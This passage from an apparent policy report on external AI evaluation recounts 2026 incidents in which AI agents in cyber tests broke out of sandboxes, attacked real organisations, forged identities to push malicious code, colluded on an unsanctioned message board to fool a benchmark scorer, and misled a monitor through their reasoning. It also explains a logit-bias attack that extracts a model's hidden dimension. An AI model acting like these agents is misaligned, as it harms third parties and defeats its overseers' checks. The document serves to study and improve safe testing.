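Supporters of voluntary arrangements can argue that they take effect faster than laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and METR's team was in place by 15 October, while the Illinois audit duty starts in 2028. Anthropic could also revise its terms during negotiations, whereas a legislature that chose the wrong interface would have to amend the law. A company may also show more to a tester it trusts than to one the state sends, particularly if it expects that a legal duty will expand.

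The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that legal duties encourage organisations to do the minimum. The Illinois law is a plausible example, since a developer with a short, vague framework will find the audit easiest to pass.

Voluntary access depends on companies continuing to want it. METR got employee-level access from one developer when several developers were under intense public pressure after their agents had attacked outside organisations. A competitor that refuses outside testers access faces no legal penalty and may release its models sooner. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, worries about companies that test mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

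The two approaches can be combined, because a legal minimum doesn't stop a company from offering more. Under the Illinois law, Anthropic could make its promises harder to break by writing METR's access and publication rights into its safety framework. From 2028 it could then be fined for violating them, though it could remove them by publishing a new framework.

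## The 2026 tests that reached real organisations

The pledges of autumn 2026 followed accidents that summer in which models from several developers, while being tested for hacking ability, attacked organisations unconnected to the tests. In the best-documented cases, the models ran without their cyber classifiers, a kind of access that outside evaluators ask for. The accidents are therefore the strongest practical argument against a mandate, although the largest happened in a developer's own tests.

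| | Anthropic's tests with Irregular | AISI's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Anthropic, in the evaluator Irregular's environment | AISI | OpenAI |
| Safeguards off | Classifiers and the usual monitoring | Cyber classifiers | Cyber safeguards, production prompts and review systems |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Restricted, until agents broke through |
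| Main gap | Nobody verified the isolation | No live monitoring and few limits on the network | An alert in June did not stop the tests |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| What changed | Conditions for outside testers, live blocking | Tighter network controls, live monitoring | Stricter isolation, benchmark disabled |

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

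After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs searched, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

Irregular, a security-testing company, provided the test environments. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models ran without classifiers. Unlike helpful-only versions, they still had their safety training,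 but it did not prevent the attacks.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in all four runs but continued. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it had identified the company as real.

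Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusions, but it could not at first reach the third.

This first search missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four. The request for an outside review thus improved the company's own account before the review began.

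Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude's reasoning kept describing the internet as part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, giving it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may also have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. An outside investigator who could read the transcripts but not rerun the models would have had trouble correcting the July account.

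Models from Meta and OpenAI also got online and compromised outside organisations during tests in Irregular's environments, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The developers blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular replied that this was neither a sandbox escape (a breakout from an isolated computing environment) nor a sophisticated attack, and that no issues remained open. ComplexDiscovery reports that the OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face breach.

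One evaluator's error could therefore affect three developers. A mandate would, at least at first, send more work to a small group of specialists, making such shared failures more likely unless someone independently checked their environments.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It left the internet connection open so that the models could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainers of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

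Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. These percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of how often each model would start such an attack by itself.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It also admits it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a justification for such access and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action.

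Errors in the task partly explain the agents' misbehaviour. In some runs, the prompt wrongly made it seem that agents could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### The breach that began inside OpenAI

No outside evaluator took part in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The agents could download software only through an internal service. On 8 July they began using that service to reach the public internet, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

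Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents shared messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly looking for ways to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which left many agents with an impossible task.

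OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the new breach began the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before another alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI then stopped the benchmark, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model.

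Keeping unsafeguarded models inside the developer doesn't make them safe. All four of Anthropic's known incidents, however, happened in Irregular's environments, while a review of recent tests in Anthropic's own sandboxes found misconfigurations but no compromise of outside systems. METR (2026), also an outside evaluator, reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The same safety conditions should therefore apply wherever such a model runs, and each additional site needs its own checks.

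### What METR could see afterwards

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days on site in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Without the additional visits beyond the original two days, Wijk and colleagues would have published a less accurate account. The first batch contained only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of intrusion. The later batch covered nearly all the agents known to have used the board. Wijk and colleagues write that the extra data led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

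They still could not run the research model that made up about 95% of the agents. They used about $400,000 of OpenAI's API credits to analyse the material and had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that Sol misled them.

OpenAI also set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the way the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue in June. (OpenAI described that decision in its own report.)

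According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this. It lasts an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. In July, Anthropic had also been discussing letting METR sample from the models, which would allow METR to repeat the experiments that changed Anthropic's explanation.

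### Keeping a test within its limits

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

By default, a cyber test should run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The tester should verify this before every evaluation, which would probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's environments. The tester should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, to look for the kind of failure OpenAI had, where the barrier existed but the agents could get through it.

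The prompt should name the permitted targets and actions and state limits as instructions. If someone leaves the internet connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Clear wording reduces the risk but cannot replace isolation, because some of GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour in AISI's simulated tests persisted under clear instructions. Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved by permitted means, because impossible tasks contributed to both AISI's incident and OpenAI's.

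Monitoring has to cover every run. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished. If it had checked a random 1% of runs, the chance of including at least one of the six runs it reported in July would have been about 6% (1 − 0.99^6). Monitoring also has to be fast, because Mythos 5's malicious software was public for only about an hour. Anthropic's new system blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

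A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic found that one of its new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A rule that blocks every connection to an unlisted address doesn't have this weakness, so testers need one alongside any AI monitor.

Someone must also keep records of the tests. Anthropic could find incidents from January and April only because it had the transcripts, and the victims it contacted had not noticed anything.

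A stop procedure should name the people who can end a test and the events that end it automatically. OpenAI's June alert reached staff who could have recommended stopping, but they judged it unnecessary. If an attempt to reach an unapproved system had automatically ended the run, nobody would have had to make that judgement. The model also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

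### What the pause cost

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models, but paused its internal ones only briefly. The outside evaluations had resumed by 31 August. If their pause began on 23 July, when Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations, it could have lasted up to 27 business days, which is longer than the 20 in the EU's Code.

Stopping was the right decision while the company didn't know how many environments were open to the internet. But for part of this period, Anthropic could test its models' hacking abilities while outsiders could not. If a developer launched a model during such a gap, the public would have only the developer's own assessment of the model's cyber risks. A developer could also prolong a pause because outside testing was inconvenient.

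A law could remove this incentive by letting developers stop tests immediately but delaying the release until the evaluator has had its full testing time. An evaluator that had used eight of its 20 days would get the remaining 12 before launch. The developer would have to tell the regulator why it had stopped the tests and which conditions would allow them to resume. During the pause, the developer should still allow tests that cannot reach outside systems, such as questions about biology or scenarios in which other models simulate the internet. Models may recognise these simulations more easily, but the results would be better than none.

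### Notice and liability

Before publishing its report, AISI contacted GitHub, where most of its agents' activity took place, and the two worked together to notify users. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the organisations it had identified. Both responded reasonably quickly once they knew about the incidents, but victims should not have to depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the test. A mandate should set deadlines for telling affected organisations and the regulator, and should require the tester and the developer to inform each other at once. The first notice could be short, since Anthropic's experience shows that early explanations may be wrong.

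Liability is harder to settle. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but that statement was about its engineering work and did not offer compensation. In OpenAI's case, CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general asked for more information and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

Suppose a test in an evaluator's environment causes $2 million of damage to a hospital. The developer supplied the model and wrote a misleading prompt, and the evaluator left the network open. Their contract can divide the cost, but it doesn't bind the hospital, which never signed it. If the evaluator is a non-profit with 20 employees, it may be unable to pay its share.

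One solution is to let the hospital claim the full amount from either the developer or the evaluator, whose contract would determine what they then owe each other. The hospital would be more likely to recover its losses, and both parties would have a reason to check the environment. However, a developer that might have to pay for an evaluator's mistakes will want more control over the evaluator. The law should limit that control to safety conditions and exclude the choice of tests and the conclusions. Evaluators would also need insurance, and if they could not afford it, a mandate might leave testing to a few large firms. The safe harbours that protect researchers from developers should not stop injured outsiders from claiming compensation.

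### What belongs in the law

The law should set the duties that protect people who have no say in the contract. For cyber tests with reduced safeguards, these are verified isolation, a written scope, live monitoring with the power to stop the test, complete records, prompt notice and compensation. The same duties should apply to the developer's own tests. Otherwise a developer could, out of habit or to justify refusing access, hold outsiders to stricter conditions than it follows when running the same model itself.

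Contracts are a better place than statutes for technical details such as the list of approved addresses, the choice of monitor, the names of the people on call and the amount of insurance. These differ between tests and will change quickly. If a statute prescribed one kind of sandbox in 2026, that kind might be insecure by 2028 but still required by law.

Internet access needs its own rule, because some tests are unrealistic without it. Under Anthropic's practices, the company works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. That is a sensible criterion, but under a mandate the developer should not make the final decision. If the two disagree, a regulator with technical staff could inspect the environment and decide. A test in which a model only answers questions about pathogens, without tools, should not have to meet the same conditions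 as one in which an agent has 34 hours to break into a network.

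## Protecting models, secrets and test material during deep access

Isolation stops an agent from attacking outsiders, but it doesn't stop testers from learning more about a model than its developer meant to reveal. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this can happen even through an ordinary API. For less than $20, they copied the final layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, using the log-probabilities that testers ask for.

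### How output scores reveal a model's hidden dimension

Before a language model chooses its next token, it computes a list of activations, the hidden state. The length of that list, h, is the model's hidden dimension. It often correlates with the model's total size, which developers of closed models tend to keep secret. The final layer turns the hidden state g into a list z, with one score for every token in the vocabulary:

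z = W · g

W is a weight matrix with one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

Every score list is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so the lists span at most h dimensions, however many tokens there are. Suppose a tiny model has the hidden state (a, b) and gives its three tokens the scores a, b and a + b. One prompt produces the scores (1, 0, 1), another produces (0, 1, 1), and a third produces (2, 3, 5), which is twice the first list plus three times the second. Every other list will also be a combination of the first two, so someone who sees only the scores can infer that h is 2.

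With a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and counts how many of the resulting lists are independent. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the method estimated 2,047.

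Commercial APIs did not return complete score lists. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" that raised or lowered a token's score. The team used the bias to push four chosen tokens into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. They then compared each token with the reference and removed the bias to get the difference between the two original scores. By repeating this for other tokens, they recovered the list four scores at a time.

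| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI, which had approved the experiment, confirmed all five dimensions and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team deleted the data it had extracted.

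The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovered only the final layer, and only up to an unknown linear transformation, which is not enough to run a model. They saw no obvious way to reach the other layers and no immediate practical consequences. Their result matters because two seemingly harmless API settings together leaked information that OpenAI had chosen not to publish.

The researchers suggested that providers remove the logit bias, add noise to the scores, or give the final layer fake extra dimensions so that the model looks wider than it is. Providers can also refuse requests that combine the bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them.

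Some countermeasures also remove functions that testers need. OpenAI had already stopped customers in 2023 from combining log-probabilities with "echo", a setting that returned the prompt along with the answer. The combination gave the model's probability for any text the user supplied, which a tester would use to measure the likelihood of a rare dangerous answer.

A non-public interface could restore this function at little risk. For a model with hidden dimension h, the attack requires at least h scores for each of more than h prompts, or over 4 million scores when h is 2,048. An interface that returned only a total score for each supplied answer would give a tester 30,000 numbers for 30,000 answers. Testers with full access to activations can find h without the attack by counting them, so the developer has to protect it through vetting and contracts.

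### What developers, evaluators and the public need to protect

Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a "mutual privacy problem" between a model's owner M and an evaluator E. Let P be what each party wants to keep private and R what each requires from the other. The problem arises when both of these overlaps contain something:

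P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need activations that the developer wants to hide, and may also want to hide test prompts that the developer wants to see. Protecting only the developer's information would leave the evaluator's prompts exposed. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing methods for external testing rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

Developers want to protect their models' weights, architecture, training methods and data. They also have reason to hide how their safeguards work, because attackers could use the details to get past them. Some other reasons for secrecy deserve less protection. A developer may keep its training data secret to make copyright claims harder, or avoid identifying model versions so that it can show evaluators a safer one than it sells. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number,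 so that evaluators could tell whether two tests used the same model without learning anything about its design.

Evaluators need to keep their unpublished questions out of the developer's training data, which is hardest when the developer runs the API and can record everything sent through it. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, not the fully secret one. Evaluators may also want to hide their methods, since a developer that knows how they score answers could train its model to score well.

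The developer and the external testers cannot waive the public's interest in keeping dangerous test material secret. Questions about cyberattacks or pathogens can themselves be hazardous, and a test may produce a working jailbreak, detailed instructions for causing harm, or a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Secrecy rules therefore have to cover the results as well as the model and the questions.

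### RUSI's framework

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to match security measures to kinds of access. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and input from 39 experts, including staff of AI developers and evaluators. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. These are their ratings for three of the kinds they consider:

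| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction of its methods | Low | Medium | — |
| Manipulation of the model | — | — | High |
| Jailbreaks | High | Medium | High |
| Use as a weapon | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
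| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | — | High |

(A dash means not applicable.)

The ability to change a model's internals is rated the most dangerous, partly because Hurel and colleagues define manipulation as a lasting change that affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. That rating would count against fine-tuning tests, but less so if the tester fine-tunes a separate copy and the developer then deletes it, because the public version stays the same. The copy could still be stolen or misused.

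The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Many of their real examples come from outside model testing, such as the 2025 theft of access tokens for a sales chatbot, which gave attackers customer data from other companies. Their closest example is Meta's release of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, weights included, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had selected the recipients but could not control what happened to the files after sharing them.

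### What each safeguard stops and costs

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Applicants with bad motives or weak security | Honest mistakes, stolen passwords | Delay, and a barrier to unknown researchers |
| Expiring credentials | Use of forgotten accounts and old keys | Misuse before the expiry date | Interrupted tests if a key expires early |
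| Least privilege (only the functions a test needs) | Use of any other function | Misuse of the permitted functions | A new request whenever the test changes |
| Audit logs | Undetected misuse | Harm before anyone reads the log | Exposure of the tests |
| On-site rooms | Copying files over the internet | What testers remember, observation by the developer | Travel and supervision |
| API for white-box analyses | Direct download of the weights | Secrets hidden in the results | Engineering and review of code |
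| Secure enclave | Each side reading the other's material | Flaws in approved code, leaks through timing | Setup and joint approval |

The cheapest security measures address the most ordinary failures. Tlaie and Farrell sort threats to remote tests by the attacker's resources and by how deliberate the attack has to be. An API key accidentally posted online ranks lowest on both scales, and having keys expire after 20 business days limits the damage. State attacks that infer secrets from a computer's timing or power consumption rank highest, and expiring keys would do little against them.

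Tlaie and Farrell would prefer on-site testing because the developer's files never leave the building. They call it unfeasible for now as a general system, because states may suspect foreign inspectors of espionage and AI has no international authority like the one for nuclear energy. Voluntary visits are feasible, as METR's team inside Anthropic shows. However, running every routine test on site would be slow and expensive. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need scalable technical infrastructure and simpler bureaucratic procedures.

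An API for white-box analyses is easier to scale. The evaluator sends a program, and the developer's server runs it on the model and returns only the result. The program might train a probe or build a steering vector without the evaluator holding the weights.

But a program with full access could also return the weights a piece at a time, so the interface has to limit how much data leaves. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, copying them all would take 1,000 days. A steering vector of 10,000 numbers takes up only about 20 kilobytes, well within the limit. The limit would not protect smaller secrets, such as the number of layers, or stop the developer from reading the evaluator's program.

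### Enclave tests in 2024 and 2026

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read, so it hides each side's material from the other. Before either side sends anything, the hardware signs a record of the software loaded in the enclave. Both sides can then check that the enclave is running the program they approved. They still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever verifies the signatures.

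*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for a secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for secret questions. A researcher wrote the test code using made-up versions of both. AISI and Anthropic reviewed and signed the code, and a secure enclave then ran it on the stand-ins, returned the result and shut down.

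In the trial, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial did not hide the model's architecture from the researcher. Trask and colleagues also warn that large models need many chips, and that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information.

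In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that kept both sides' confidential material hidden. Outside evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI tested the model with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. Google could not see the model's responses either. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) adds that the Singapore prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in that country.

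Google's announcement gives no test scores, so the main result is that two organisations with real secrets could agree to such an arrangement and make it work. It also partly answers a doubt Tlaie and Farrell raised in 2025 about whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, though Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models. The test protected the evaluators' questions much better than an ordinary API does, but they only sent prompts and received answers, so they had no deeper access to the model. Google also owned both the model and the cloud service, so somebody independent should verify the hardware's signatures in later tests.

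Slower computing is no longer a strong objection to using an enclave. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the enclave itself at less than 5%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after some tuning, models on newer chips run almost as fast with this protection as without it. Agreeing on a test probably adds more time than the slowdown does.

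### A fine-tuning test from application to deletion

Suppose a law gives vetted evaluators a right to fine-tune closed models. A non-profit with 15 employees suspects that a model's knowledge of hazardous biology has been suppressed but not removed. It applies to the regulator to fine-tune a copy of the model on up to 128 examples at a time, as Che and colleagues did, and to score the result on a multiple-choice test. The application names the two employees who will run the test.

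The regulator checks the two employees, their conflicts of interest and the non-profit's security. A biosecurity specialist working for the regulator reads the training examples and the test questions, which the developer never sees. The developer can object on security grounds, but the regulator decides.

The developer then places a copy of the model in an enclave with no connection to its public service. It gives the regulator the copy's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The two employees receive hardware security keys that expire after the test. The keys let them upload examples, start training and read scores, but not download the original or the fine-tuned model. Both sides rehearse with a small open model first, so a faulty connection doesn't use up testing time. The 20 business days start once the real copy works.

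The evaluators first measure the copy's scores in biology and general knowledge. They fine-tune it on biology papers and measure both scores again, then repeat the process on a fresh copy with harmless texts. If the biology score rises from 26% to 66% after the biology papers but barely changes after the harmless texts, the model probably still had the knowledge. The general knowledge score shows whether the training damaged the model.

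Only scores leave the enclave. To test whether the model could write a usable laboratory plan, for example, a second model inside the enclave could grade the plans, and a biologist could check a few of them in a secure room. The evaluators would get less detail, but no instructions for a pathogen would leave the building.

A rise of 40 points is serious, so the evaluators inform the developer and the regulator within 24 hours. Hurel and colleagues also recommend that dangerous abilities be reported within a fixed number of hours. The developer has ten business days to check the report for confidential details, but it cannot block the conclusion. The evaluators publish the scores and the general method, but not the training examples.

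After the regulator has checked the scores, the enclave deletes the fine-tuned copies, and the keys expire. The developer keeps the original version and the evaluators keep their examples and settings, so they can easily repeat the training if anyone disputes the result.

The enclave is the weakest part of this plan, because the trials in 2024 and 2026 only ran models and did not train any. Until someone shows that a frontier model can be fine-tuned in an enclave, the developer might have to use its own isolated server and promise not to look at the examples.

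### Who should keep the logs

The Commission can order a company to disable logs that would reveal the Commission's tests, although this makes misuse harder to notice. Other evaluators face the same conflict but usually have only a company's promise. According to Isaac and colleagues, Google and its testers had long used "zero-logging" rules and contracts.

The safeguards in RUSI's framework favour the developer here, because they include reviews of session logs and the tester's query patterns, which could reveal the tests. Carlini and colleagues also point to a privacy problem with monitoring. To catch an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts, a provider would have to pool the queries of all its customers.

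A log divided between the developer and the regulator could work for these evaluators too. The developer would see which approved program ran and how much computing power it used. The enclave would encrypt the prompts and answers so that only the regulator could open them, for example if someone stole credentials or broke the rules.

A fixed set of questions allows tighter control. The evaluator registers the hash of its question file beforehand, and the enclave rejects any other questions. Someone who stole the key could then only rerun the registered test.

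Double-blind testing suits benchmarks much better than open-ended red teaming. It would not work for a red teamer who writes each prompt in response to the last answer. If every change of plan needed a joint review as long as the one in 2024, 50 changes would take about 23 hours of meetings. Red teamers need advance approval for a type of activity, such as trying to get pathogen instructions in any language, and a sealed transcript that the regulator can inspect later.

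Hidden tests are also harder to challenge, because a developer that never saw the tasks could not point out errors such as ExploitGym's impossible targets. If the developer disputes a result, a neutral expert could examine a sample of the tasks and transcripts without passing them on.

### The burden on small organisations

Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical measures in their framework and ask both sides to share most of the rest. They do not estimate the costs. An evaluator's share includes staff screening, security training, rules for storing transcripts and a security assessment before it gets access. One full-time security specialist would make up 5 to 7% of the staff of an organisation with 15 to 20 employees, such as Apollo.

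The computers may cost less than the software development and staff time. In the 2024 trial, each organisation's part of the system needed at least two machines with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, in addition to the rented enclave. But OpenMined had worked on its software for nearly a decade by the time of the Google test, which also involved Google's security, legal and engineering staff. A small developer would struggle to build such a system alone. Most of the laws and bills have thresholds that exempt small developers, but a small developer that trained a very large model could still be covered.

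Shared services would help both evaluators and developers. If five developers each ran their own security checks on eight evaluators, that would take 40 checks, while a single accreditation body would need only eight. A regulator could also run one enclave service for all of them. Common standards would make this easier. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, partly to inform voluntary standards.

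Not every test needs the strictest protection. The Swahili researcher plans to publish her questions, so she has little reason to hide them from the developer for long. She needs vetting, an expiring key and a safe way to store dangerous answers, but not an enclave. A developer that wants her to meet the same conditions as someone with access to the weights should have to explain why to the regulator.

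Contract terms can burden evaluators as much as technical safeguards do. Hurel and colleagues list "IP non-compete clauses" among the possible safeguards. A broad clause could bar an evaluator from testing rival developers' models, and a small organisation with few clients might not survive this. A narrower clause, forbidding the evaluator to use the developer's secrets in work for anyone else, would protect those secrets just as well.
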